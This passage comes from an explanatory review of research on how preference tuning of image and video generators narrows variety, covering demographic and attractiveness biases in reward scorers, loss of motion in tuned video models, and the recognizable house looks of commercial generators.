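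The comparison with the base model is less vulnerable to this problem than the comparison between methods, because the base model has no tuning settings to choose. Badly chosen settings for the tuned model can still exaggerate the loss, as may have happened with Flow-GRPO on DivGenBench. It is harder to attribute the whole loss to bad settings, because separate teams found it with different generators, scorers and measures, and the Flow-GRPO paper includes images of it in its own method.

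## Do the people in generated images become more alike?

On DivGenBench, Flow-GRPO made the faces in FLUX.1-dev's images 40% more similar, but a face-similarity score doesn't show which people the model stopped generating. Several audits address this, mostly by testing preference scorers. These scorers tend to favour attractive faces, and some also favour White ones, so tuning with them should make such faces more common. Only one of the audits fine-tuned generators and examined the people in their images, and it did so on a small scale.

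### Raters prefer attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) traced a preference for attractive faces from human raters to the models that score images, and then to the generated images, in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four portraits. The participants believed that all the portraits were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They also rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked, from 0 to 100.

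The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so the more attractive face could not be ranked higher because a generator had drawn it better. Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other, both when they were asked about "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and when they were asked about "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006). The bias was stronger with the second wording (p = 0.028), which suggests developers could reduce it by asking a different question.

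These p-values show that the bias is unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure its size. The participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just put a face first might have rated it more attractive to be consistent. Attractiveness ratings from a separate group would rule this out.

Mannering and colleagues also used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. When attractive generated faces were compared with less attractive photographs, the generated faces led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. When the photographs showed the more attractive faces, the photographs led by only 12 Elo points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points instead of 34). The researchers chose these match-ups to demonstrate a risk, so the results don't measure the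 bias on any real leaderboard.

### Which faces score higher

To test the scorers, Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits and used an editing network to strengthen or weaken one feature at a time. CelebA-HQ labels 40 features, including "attractive", "young" and "chubby", and four edits of each feature in each portrait gave 16,000 images. They then calculated how closely each scorer's ratings followed the strength of the edit:

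| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other feature |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest features for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, neither of which was trained on the preference comparisons used for the other scorers. Several of those other scorers started out as CLIP, so they probably acquired their attractiveness bias from the human choices in those comparisons.

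ImageReward was the least affected, and its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. The annotators also described and rated each image before ranking it, which may have focused them on quality. When Mannering and colleagues gave the scorers a detailed caption for each portrait instead of "a photo of a face", ImageReward's bias disappeared, but the other scorers remained biased.

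The editing network may have changed other things along with attractiveness, such as age or image quality. Real photographs avoid this problem, and in two collections labelled for attractiveness, HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Correlations were also modest for ordinary portraits from five generators, between 0.07 and 0.35 for the four most biased scorers. The 0.68 figure therefore describes edits to a single feature, and in more varied images other differences have more effect on the scores. However, tuning can amplify even a weak bias.

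### Faces after fine-tuning

Mannering and colleagues then fine-tuned two generators by passing gradients back through a scorer. They used AlignProp with HPSv2.1 to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, and DRaFT with PickScore to tune a small generator that takes no prompt and produces only portraits. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 images and estimated attractiveness with a network trained on people's ratings of real photographs.

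Average predicted attractiveness trended upward in both generators. The spread in attractiveness also shrank, but partly because many faces were already near the top of the scale.

For the portrait generator, the researchers also made 1,000 images before and after tuning, using the same seeds, and classified each face by age, gender and race. Faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and those the classifier had labelled non-White before tuning were often labelled White afterwards. Only the weights changed between the two sets of images, so this supports the idea that a generator's default output can become less diverse.

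However, the portrait generator is much simpler than a commercial one, and DRaFT trained it with only one scorer. Tuning also removed visible defects, and a classifier might rate a face with fewer defects as younger or more attractive. It would be more informative to repeat the test on a current generator, using prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", with and without a KL penalty.

### Asking for an unattractive face

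In another experiment, Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They used ReNO instead of fine-tuning the generators. ReNO keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise until the image scores higher. It calculates how each value in the noise affects the score, changes the noise slightly, generates a new image and repeats.

After 20 steps with HPSv2.1, the average predicted attractiveness of faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 is supposed to take the prompt into account, but PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 while its images came to match the prompt less closely.

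Optimization shifted almost the whole range of attractiveness in PixArt-α's faces upward but barely narrowed it, with the standard deviation falling from 0.14 to 0.13. This is a loss of requested variety, because a user who asks for an unattractive face gets an attractive one.

In a longer test with 100 images for each of three prompts, optimization raised attractiveness whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Of the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group looked younger. The classifier labelled every face White before and after optimization, so this test can't show an effect on race.

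### Taking attractiveness out of the score

Mannering and colleagues propose a simple correction. If S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, the adjusted score is

Ŝ = S + β₀·A + β₁

A negative β₀ lowers the scores of more attractive faces by more, and β₁ shifts all the scores by the same amount. Suppose one portrait scores 10.0 and has an attractiveness of 0.9, while another scores 9.4 and has an attractiveness of 0.4. With β₀ = −1.5 and β₁ = 1, the adjusted scores are 9.65 and 9.80, so the second portrait now ranks higher.

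The method chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimize

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ·I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero if you can't predict anything about a face's score from its attractiveness. A larger λ removes more of the bias but changes the scores more.

The researchers paired each of five generators with each of four scorers. For each pair, they set the two numbers using 1,000 images and tested them on another 9,000. The adjustment reduced the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 pairs, the adjusted correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

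These tests used finished images, so they don't show what would happen if a generator trained on the adjusted score. Tuning changes the images, so numbers calibrated on the original generator might stop working. The generator might also learn to exploit flaws in the attractiveness predictor, as it can with a scorer. The correction also depends on how the predictor rates beauty, and reducing the effect of attractiveness doesn't necessarily remove a preference for a particular race. Mannering and colleagues consider the effect of instruction wording a more durable finding, because better instructions could reduce the bias before it enters the data.

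### Race and sexualized images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO, with three fast generators and 15 occupations. They wanted to start with images of people of different races, using prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". The generators rarely produced some groups from such prompts, so the researchers used another generator to create reference images of, for example, a Black female doctor. They then adjusted the starting noise until the plain prompt produced someone similar.

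From there, they adjusted the noise again to raise a scorer's rating. With either HPS or ImageReward as the scorer, the classifier relabelled more than 80% of the Black subjects as White. Across all non-White groups, the average share relabelled as White was 89% for HPS, 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Almost all the people who were White in the starting images were still labelled White.

The shift toward White faces depends on what the scorers favour and isn't just a return to the generator's usual output. If noise chosen to produce an unusual result were fragile, any large change to it would send the image back to that usual output, whether the score was raised or lowered. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score, most non-White subjects remained non-White, and HPS and ImageReward turned more of the other subjects Black.

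The same study found that some scorers increased sexualization. Its prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women doing ordinary things, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. PickScore had the largest overall effect of the scorers tested. When it was raised, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexualized rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the visible body that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

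The changes in gender were less consistent. Optimizing for ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women in the occupation images into men, according to the classifier, whereas optimizing for HPSv2.1 mostly turned men into women in Mannering and colleagues' portraits. The scorers and prompts both differed, so either could explain the contrast. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scores for similar images of men and women and found that the scorers tended to give higher scores to whichever gender was more common in an occupation. There were many exceptions in which men scored higher in mostly female jobs, but not the reverse.

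The 80% figure does not predict how a tuned model would behave, because the weights stayed frozen. Noise optimization pushes each image as far as it can toward a higher score, while fine-tuning changes how likely the generator is to produce any given image from random noise. The experiment also used one-step generators, which may respond differently from models that take many steps.

The direction of the bias still matters for fine-tuning. Suppose a base model draws four White doctors for every non-White one, and each image of a White doctor scores higher by β, the weight on the KL penalty. At the optimum, the ratio rises from 4:1 to 4 × 2.72, or about 11:1, and the share of non-White doctors falls from 20% to 8%. If the gap were one-tenth as large, the share would fall only to about 18%. Estimating the effect on a real generator would require measuring the typical score gap and how far training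 moves the model.

### What changes when only skin lightness changes

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, ran a much more controlled test of the scorers by slightly lightening or darkening the skin in each image and changing nothing else. The test used 210 photographs and 54 generated faces, with six altered versions of each. For scorers that take a prompt, Xu used the neutral text "a photo".

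For the photographs, the LAION predictor and PickScore usually scored the original higher than versions with the skin tone changed in either direction. Applying the same change to the background instead lowered the scores similarly. This suggests that the two scorers penalized the edit itself and not just the change in skin tone.

The audit also measured what would happen if a developer repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of four versions. The shifts below are in degrees on a standard scale of skin lightness, on which about 26° is one level of the six-level Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use:

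| Scorer | Penalty for altering skin in photographs | Shift when choosing among generated faces | Shift when choosing among photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | Clear | 26.1° darker | No clear shift |
| PickScore | Clear | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| HPSv2 | None | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| ImageReward | Too weak to confirm | No clear shift | No clear shift |

The paper's title overstates its results. PickScore slightly favoured darker skin in photographs, while HPSv2 slightly favoured lighter skin. Edits also didn't always lower the score, and PickScore scored strongly blurred photographs higher than the originals.

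HPSv2 scores vary within a narrow range. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of HPSv2.1 scores for PixArt-α's unoptimized faces was 0.009. Compared with that, the average difference of 0.0022 that Xu found between versions with lighter and darker skin is small but not obviously trivial, though Xu calls it negligible. The difference also fits the selection test, in which HPSv2 had the largest shift on photographs.

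HPSv2 was also the only scorer whose response differed reliably between racial groups. It tended to give higher scores to lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces and to darker versions of Black faces. With only about 30 photographs per group, the audit could easily have missed smaller differences in the other scorers.

### Can the two audits be reconciled?

The results from Xu and from Abdel Magid and colleagues can both be correct because they measure different things. Suppose a photograph of a Black man scores 5.0, and making his skin lighter or darker lowers the score to 4.9. A photograph of a White man scores 5.3, and the same edits lower it to 5.2. Xu's test would show an equal penalty for lightening and darkening, while a comparison of the two original photographs would show that the White man's scores 0.3 higher.

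Lightening someone's skin a little also doesn't change their perceived race, which depends on facial features and hair as well. Noise optimization can replace the whole person, so it can exploit differences that a small edit would never produce. Xu agrees that the skin-lightness results neither confirm nor refute the findings about race.

Elsewhere in the earlier study, Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scores across sets of generated images in which the people differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". Some of this ranking may come from how image generators render different groups, since Xu's results for generated faces in the skin-lightness audit often didn't hold for photographs.

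But skin lightness alone is unlikely to explain why HPS ranked White people highest, because HPSv2 gave higher scores to darker skin on Xu's generated faces. Other features, or differences in image quality between groups, must matter more. Scoring a large set of real photographs with similar lighting, poses and expressions would help separate these explanations.

### Body size

The scorers may favor thin faces as well as attractive ones. In Mannering and colleagues' editing test, making a face chubbier lowered its HPSv2.1 score more consistently than any other change except making it less attractive. Chubbiness also correlated negatively with MPS (−0.46) and HPSv3 (−0.45) scores. The edits were to faces, so the results may not apply to whole bodies.

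Xu tried to test the effect of body shape directly by stretching or squeezing the torso in generated images. Three of the four scorers rated the original image higher than the edited ones, but their scores mostly tracked the amount of distortion. Within sets of edits to the same image, scores had a correlation of −0.40 with distortion and almost zero with measured body width. The width measurement barely responded to the edits, so the experiment can't show whether the scorers give thinner people higher scores.

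A follow-up used photographs of 62 athletes with different builds. Scores from the LAION predictor and HPSv2 initially appeared to depend on body shape, but the relationship was no longer clear after Xu accounted for height, sex and sport. Weightlifters and runners also differ in clothing, poses and surroundings, and 62 people are too few to separate all of these influences.

### Beauty norms before preference tuning

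A generator may already produce a narrow range of people before preference tuning begins. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its early versions on images chosen with the LAION predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* examined how this kind of selection affects who appears in the data by comparing the captions of about 1.2 billion images with those of the subset that scored at least 6.5 out of 10.

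Captions mentioning women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common in the high-scoring subset than expected by chance, while those mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common. Captions mentioning Asian or African people were better represented than those mentioning White or European people, but this is hard to interpret because captions often leave out race when the subject is White. The audit searched only captions, so it can't show how the predictor scores particular faces.

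The predictor's training data came from a limited group of people. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography competition site. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. The predictor's creator relied partly on his own taste to decide how to combine the three sources. Any resulting bias could enter a base model through its training data, before preference tuning begins.

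In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found narrow beauty norms in images from two openly available generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. Their prompts described men, women and non-binary people with positive, negative or neutral traits. Sixty UK social media users, all women or non-binary people, rated 1,200 images, with three people rating each.

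The raters put 86.5% of the images in the three lightest categories of the Fitzpatrick scale and judged 74% of the people to be between 18 and 34. They also rated 22% of the images as somewhat or strongly sexualized. F-Lite's developers had trained it only on images labelled safe for work, but it still produced some nudity.

Dinkar and colleagues expected the generators to follow unflattering prompts poorly, but the evidence was mixed. In some examples, men described as having "deep wrinkles" had smooth skin, and women described as having "narrow lips" had full ones. Yet images of women made from negative descriptions matched their prompts best overall. The generators could therefore produce many of these features, though they sometimes didn't.

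This study didn't compare models before and after preference tuning. Mannering and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as a model without such tuning. This suggests that other causes, such as training data, can make young, light-skinned people the default. To attribute these norms to preference tuning, researchers would have to show that the norms are stronger in the tuned version of a model than in the untuned version.

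### The limits of race and gender classifiers

These studies measure which race and gender a classifier assigns to a generated person, because generated people have no race or gender of their own. Abdel Magid and colleagues took portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender, and averaged the portraits' CLIP embeddings for each of eight groups (four races by two genders). They then gave each generated image the label of the group whose average was closest to the image's own embedding.

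This avoids training a system to classify people by race, but it still assigns every image to one of the eight groups, even when the person looks mixed-race or belongs to another group. CLIP embeddings also respond to lighting and background. If optimization made an image brighter, the classifier might label the person White even if their facial features hadn't changed.

Such errors probably can't explain the whole result. The classifier had already labelled the subjects Black before optimization, so it would have to mislabel more than 80% of the same people afterwards. The example images also show clear changes in appearance. But small shifts, such as a few percentage points after fine-tuning, could easily come from classifier errors. Researchers could check this by asking people to label a random sample of images without telling them which ones came from the tuned model.

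Mannering and colleagues used a different classifier for race, age and gender, along with their own attractiveness predictor. The predictor agreed with the "attractive" labels on 81% of test photographs. That is accurate enough to detect a large change in the average, but many individual faces will be misclassified. The labels also reflect the tastes of the people who assigned them.

Human raters don't remove all of these problems. Dinkar and colleagues' raters agreed fairly well about skin tone (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about whether an image seemed to have a beauty filter (0.30). Researchers also need to measure facial similarity, because demographic labels can't show whether a generator keeps drawing the same person. A set of portraits could contain equal numbers of men and women from every racial group and still repeat one face within each group.

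## What does preference tuning do to variety in video?

Most video generators denoise all the frames of a clip together, and developers can tune them with the same DPO and reward methods they use for image generators. Clips from a tuned generator can therefore repeat faces, styles and compositions, as images do. They can also resemble each other in how people and objects move, how the camera moves and how much the scene changes. For example, a tuned generator might show every dancer swaying slowly in front of a fixed camera.

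Many developers tune video generators with scorers built for single images. If a scorer such as PickScore rates each frame separately and training uses the average, a clip earns the same reward whether its frames play in order, in reverse or shuffled. *OnlineVPO* (2024) found that image scorers were poor at picking the clip that human annotators had judged best, in a test of about 100 prompts with eight clips each. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), tuning a video generator on PickScore soon lowered its overall score on the VBench-2.0 benchmark far below the base model's.

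### Who appears in the clips

The most detailed measurements of variety in tuned video concern people. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VideoBiasEval, a test built around 42 actions such as baking, praying and driving. Forty-two prompts describe only "a person" doing each action, and another 294 also name one of seven ethnic groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino). Each generator made ten videos per prompt with different seeds. Three vision-language models then labelled the person's gender and ethnicity by majority vote, using 16 frames from each video. On 400 videos, these labels had a correlation with human labels of 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

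Cai and colleagues started from VCM-VC2, a fast model distilled from the generator VideoCrafter-2. They made three tuned versions by adding a reward to the distillation, using HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 or PickScore to rate the frames. They measured gender on the prompts that name an ethnicity, as

(men − women) / total

A score of 0.80 means that about 90% of the people are men. The ethnicity counts below come from the 420 videos whose prompts say only "a person":

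| Model | Gender score | Men | White | Other groups that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCM-VC2 | 0.803 | 90% | 374 | 34 Middle Eastern, 7 East Asian, 5 Black |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 0.912 | 96% | 364 | 56 Middle Eastern |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.227 | 61% | 390 | 30 Middle Eastern |
| Tuned with PickScore | 0.371 | 69% | 371 | 36 Middle Eastern, 8 Black, 3 Latino, 2 East Asian |

Tuning with HPSv2.0 increased the share of men in output that was already mostly male, while tuning with HPSv2.1 or PickScore made the output much more balanced. These shifts match the scorers' biases. On images of the same actions, HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, and the other two scored women about 0.1 standard deviations higher than men. Preference tuning can therefore increase one kind of variety when the scorer's bias is opposite to the base model's.

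Cai and colleagues do not report the ethnicity counts, which have to be worked out from their published scores. Each score is a group's share of the videos minus the share it would have if all groups were equally common. They give that equal share as one-seventh, but the scores add up correctly only if it is one divided by the number of groups that appeared. With that correction, every score corresponds to a whole number of videos out of 420. The correction matters because Cai and colleagues credit HPSv2.1 with improving the balance for White people, when White people's share rose from 89% to 93%.

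The changes in ethnicity are much smaller than those in gender, partly because the base model had little ethnic variety to lose. Both versions of HPS removed Black and East Asian people from the default output, but these groups had appeared in only 12 of the 420 videos. With so few videos, some of the difference between models could be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues also compared two publicly released tuned models with their base models. InstructVideo, tuned with HPSv2.0, showed slightly more men (76% against 74%) and White people (98% against 97%) than its base. T2V-Turbo showed men in 92% of videos, up from 88% for its base, VideoCrafter-2, while the share of White people stayed at 89%. Distillation may account for about half of that increase, because VCM-VC2, which was distilled from the same base without any reward, already showed men in 90% of videos. T2V-Turbo's developers also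 used HPSv2.1, the scorer that moved VCM-VC2 strongly toward women, but they combined it with two video-text scorers, so the rest of the training setup can evidently outweigh one scorer's bias.

### Scorers with a chosen bias

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that preference data can change who appears in a video. Cai and colleagues used 100 images of men and 100 of women for each of 294 combinations of ethnicity and action. Within each combination, they paired every image of a man with every image of a woman, which gave 2.94 million pairs in total. They made two datasets from these pairs, one with the man always labelled as preferred and one with the woman. They then added about 538,000 ordinary preference pairs to each dataset, trained a scorer on each, and used each scorer to tune VCM-VC2.

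The scorer trained to prefer men raised the share of men from 90% to 98%, and the scorer trained to prefer women lowered it to 65%. Since the two datasets differed only in their gender labels, the labels must have caused the gap. The actions most sensitive to tuning were sleeping, stretching and reading.

However, a scorer with a larger bias did not always have a larger effect. The scorer trained to prefer women favoured them by 0.74 standard deviations, far more than HPSv2.1 did, yet it left slightly more men in the videos. HPSv2.1 may have favoured women indirectly, through features such as attractiveness. When Mannering and colleagues optimized portraits for HPSv2.1, most of the gender changes were from male to female.

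Cai and colleagues did not train a neutral scorer, because they expected it to reinforce the base model's imbalance. But with a KL penalty, a scorer that rates men and women equally should leave the imbalance unchanged. A scorer that favours the rarer group can correct the imbalance, but developers would need to know the base model's bias first and stop training before it overcorrects.

### Steadier people or stiller clips?

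VideoBiasEval also measures whether a person's apparent identity stays the same during a clip. Its Temporal Attribute Stability score is the percentage of frames whose label matches the label for the whole video. If 14 of 16 frames show a woman and two show a man, the score for gender is 87.5%.

Tuning raised the share of videos with the same ethnicity label in every frame from 57% to 71% with HPSv2.0, 83% with HPSv2.1 and 76% with PickScore. The share with the same gender label in every frame rose from 89% to between 94% and 98%. Cai and colleagues warn that tuning can make a stereotyped portrayal more persistent as well as more frequent. A steady identity is an improvement in itself, though, because a baker should remain the same person throughout a clip.

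A frozen clip would also get a perfect stability score, because all its frames are identical. A higher score could therefore mean either that a generator has become better at keeping a face consistent or that it has stopped moving the person's head.

### Measurements of motion

The usual measure of motion is VBench's dynamic degree, the percentage of clips that move more than a set amount. Three studies report it before and after tuning:

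- Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *VideoDPO*, applied DPO to three generators. For each of 10,000 prompts, they made four clips and paired the one with the highest automatic score with the one with the lowest. The score combined image quality, consistency between frames, amount of motion and fit to the prompt.
- Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, applied ordinary DPO to a generator at Snap, using people's choices between pairs of five-second clips.
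- Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, tuned the generator Wan2.1 with VideoAlign, a scorer trained on human ratings of video. It has separate scores for text alignment, visual quality and motion quality.

| Generator | Training signal | Dynamic degree before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | Automatic score, DPO | 42.5 | 32.6 |
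| T2V-Turbo | Automatic score, DPO | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| CogVideo | Automatic score, DPO | 31.3 | 38.9 |
| Snap's generator, MotionBench prompts | Human choices, DPO | 83.7 | 72.6 |
| Snap's generator, VideoJAM-bench prompts | Human choices, DPO | 84.2 | 80.3 |
| Wan2.1 | VideoAlign | 54.2 | 2.8 |
| Wan2.1 | VideoAlign, with HPSv3 replacing visual quality | 54.2 | 5.6 |

Tuning doesn't always reduce motion, but it can do so drastically. Choi and colleagues trained Wan2.1 with VideoAlign as the scorer, and afterward only about one in 36 of its clips counted as moving. They used no term to keep the model close to the base model, so the result shows what the scorer rewards without that constraint.

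Overall benchmark scores can hide a loss of motion. With HPSv3 in the mixture, Wan2.1's overall VBench score rose from 76.0 to 80.4, even though its videos had lost almost all their motion.

Results for GRPO are harder to interpret. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Flow-GRPO barely changed Wan2.1's dynamic degree (55.6), but it barely changed overall quality either. On SkyReels, which animates a starting image, dynamic degree fell from 64.6 to 41.5, but HPSv3 and VBench scores fell too, so the training had gone badly. They took their DanceGRPO figure for Wan2.1, 58.3, from another paper that used different sampling settings, so comparing it with 54.2 would not show whether DanceGRPO adds motion.

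### Why training can favour stillness

A scorer that rates frames separately rewards a generator for holding a good pose. If three frames score 21, 22 and 23, the clip averages 22, but a clip frozen on the last frame would score 23. Movement also brings blur and awkward poses, which can lower a frame's score. This is a plausible explanation for the loss of motion, but the experiments on Wan2.1 don't isolate this effect, because motion had collapsed before HPSv3 replaced the visual-quality score.

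There is better evidence against some scorers designed for video. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) took clips produced by editing models and made three altered copies of each. Two copies repeated every second or every fourth frame to make the motion choppier, and the third repeated the first frame throughout. They then recorded how often a scorer rated an altered copy highest. Random guessing would do this 75% of the time, since three of the four candidates were altered.

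| Scorer | Altered copy rated highest |
|---|---|
| Composite of appearance and consistency between frames | 97% |
| The same composite without the consistency term | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 98% |

The overall scores from VideoScore and VideoReward are close to what guessing would give, which suggests that losing motion has little effect on them rather than raising them. But stillness does raise the consistency term, which is highest when all frames are identical, and VideoReward's motion-quality score, which rose on average from −0.65 for the original clips to −0.13 for frozen ones. VideoReward is the scorer that Choi and colleagues call VideoAlign, so this probably helps explain why Wan2.1's videos stopped moving even though its reward included motion quality.

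People disagreed with these scorers. In a study with 25 raters, 96% of votes favoured the original over the copy that repeated every second frame. But human preferences can also bias a generator toward stillness when the clips being compared differ in more than motion. Wu and colleagues found that a typical pair might contain a nearly static clip without visible flaws and a livelier one with distorted limbs. The rater reasonably chooses the first, and DPO then makes the generator's clips more static as well as cleaner.

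When Li and colleagues tuned the editing model UniVideo with the composite score, motion fell by 61% in clips that had real motion, while the match to the text improved. Tuning CogVideoX-2b with the same score increased motion by 19% in a test on eight source videos. Tuning with VideoScore reduced motion in both models, by 21% and 42%. Using a scorer that favors still clips therefore risks reducing motion, and the size of that risk depends on the generator and training. According to Li and colleagues, LongCat-Video's developers also reported that reward training led to static clips, and they combined several rewards to counter this.

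### Keeping the motion

*DenseDPO* makes both clips in a pair from the same real video, rather than generating each from independent noise. Wu and colleagues blend the video with two different samples of noise, so that each mixture is 65% to 80% noise, and the generator denoises both. The resulting clips have similar motion but different details. Raters compare them one second at a time, because a clip can be better at the start and worse at the end. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment.

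This method scored 84.7 for dynamic degree on MotionBench and 85.4 on VideoJAM-bench, both slightly above the untuned model. It was about as good as ordinary DPO on visual quality and fit to the prompt, and it used a third as many labelled pairs of videos. Matching the motion without the second-by-second labels gave a lower dynamic degree on MotionBench (80.0) and lower visual quality.

Another approach is to reward motion directly. Choi and colleagues added a reward based on optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Wan2.1's dynamic degree rose to 75.0 and its overall VBench score to 84.1. The dynamic degree score also relies on optical flow, so part of that score's gain may come from training on something close to the test. *SHIFT* (2026) uses similar rewards to restore motion in models that animate a still image.

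Rewarding movement can also lead to overoptimization through shaking, which counts as movement. Li and colleagues addressed this by training their scorer to rate the original clip above both slowed copies and copies with random jitter in every frame. Tuning with this scorer changed motion by only 1% in UniVideo and 9% in CogVideoX-2b. When trained without the jittered copies, the scorer rated the original clip higher than a jittered one only 53% of the time, close to chance.

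### Variety between clips

Dynamic degree measures movement within a clip, so it can't show whether movement varies from clip to clip. Ten clips of a street that all use the same slow pan to the left would have plenty of motion but almost no variety. Tuning could also reduce motion in every clip while leaving the locations, people and camera angles as varied as before.

VideoBiasEval compares clips made with different seeds, but only by the gender and ethnicity of the people in them. The expectation that tuned clips become more alike in composition, style and camera movement rests mainly on the image experiments and the theory behind them. That theory should apply to video, since training makes high-scoring clips more common whatever they contain. *DenseDPO* also suggests that motion, like layout in images, settles early in denoising. Clips that started from a real video with 75% noise still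 followed that video's motion, so tuning that narrows the early steps could narrow movement as well as composition. But the fall in default variety could be larger or smaller in video than the roughly 50% that Liu and colleagues found in images.

Measuring how preference tuning affects variety in video would require several clips per prompt from the base and tuned models, with separate comparisons of appearance, subject motion and camera path. Both models would also need the same guidance setting, because guidance can change motion without any tuning. In tests by Choi and colleagues, turning guidance on raised Wan2.1's dynamic degree from 54.2 to 65.3 but lowered that of SkyReels from 64.6 to 48.0.

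## Why do commercial image generators have a recognizable look?

When a prompt doesn't specify a style, commercial image generators often produce glossy pictures with smooth surfaces, dramatic light and the subject in the middle of the frame. A product's default look is called its house aesthetic. Preference tuning is a plausible cause, because some common scorers reward similar features. But companies also shape the look through the images they train on, the strength of guidance and software that rewrites users' prompts.

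### What the look consists of

In early 2023, Roland Meyer, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, examined pictures from Midjourney, a popular commercial generator. He found that many of them seemed to glow from within, set warm, earthy colours against metallic blues or greens, and combined deep shadows with brightly lit areas (The Economist, *Art made by artificial intelligence is developing a style of its own*, 2023).

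In *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, Sam Goree describes a Midjourney picture made from the one-word prompt "Armadillo". The animal is in the centre, and the ground, background and sky divide the picture almost exactly into thirds. The landscape seems lit from every side, although the light on the animal comes from behind. The dirt looks clean. The colours are muted yellows and blues, so a Midjourney picture can be recognizable without being highly saturated.

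Goree also compared average images, which show the mean colour at each position across many pictures. Only features that usually appear in the same place stay visible. The Midjourney average was blue around the edges of its top third, which suggests that many pictures had a sky and a horizon at a similar height. The average of real photographs did not have this blue area.

A second comparison found much less fine texture in Midjourney's images than in photographs. This fits the impression of smoothness, but resizing and compression also change fine texture, so the comparison would be more convincing if all the images had been processed the same way.

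The look can persist even when the prompt asks for something else. In Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI's Mysterious "Black Box"?*, Noam Elcott and Tim Trombley asked SDXL for a Dorothea Lange photograph of a mother and child on a truck. Lange documented rural poverty during the Great Depression, but the people in SDXL's image had airbrushed skin, white teeth and clean clothes, like actors in a publicity photo. DALL·E 3, Grok and FLUX drew anatomy far better, but Elcott and Trombley thought the pictures still looked little like Lange's. They conclude that newer models have made the problem of style worse, though they show only a few examples.

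House aesthetics also change between versions, so a description of one version may not fit the next. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, said that the version released in March 2023 reduced some of the previous version's tendencies. FLUX.1, released in 2024, became known for waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. In July 2025, its developer, Black Forest Labs, promised 'No "AI look"' when it released FLUX.1 Krea, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*.

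### Can people tell the products apart?

Varghese (2025), in *Platform Vernaculars*, analysed 306 images, 102 each from Midjourney 6.0, SDXL 1.0 and Flux Pro. Varghese also interviewed 16 visual professionals and surveyed 430. In a recognition test, professionals identified Flux 82% of the time, Midjourney 78% and Stable Diffusion 71%.

The products differed in ways that professionals might notice. Midjourney's images had dramatic lighting in 91% of cases and scored 4.5 out of 5 for colour saturation. Flux's images looked more like commercial photography. Stable Diffusion's output was the most variable, which may explain why people recognized it least often.

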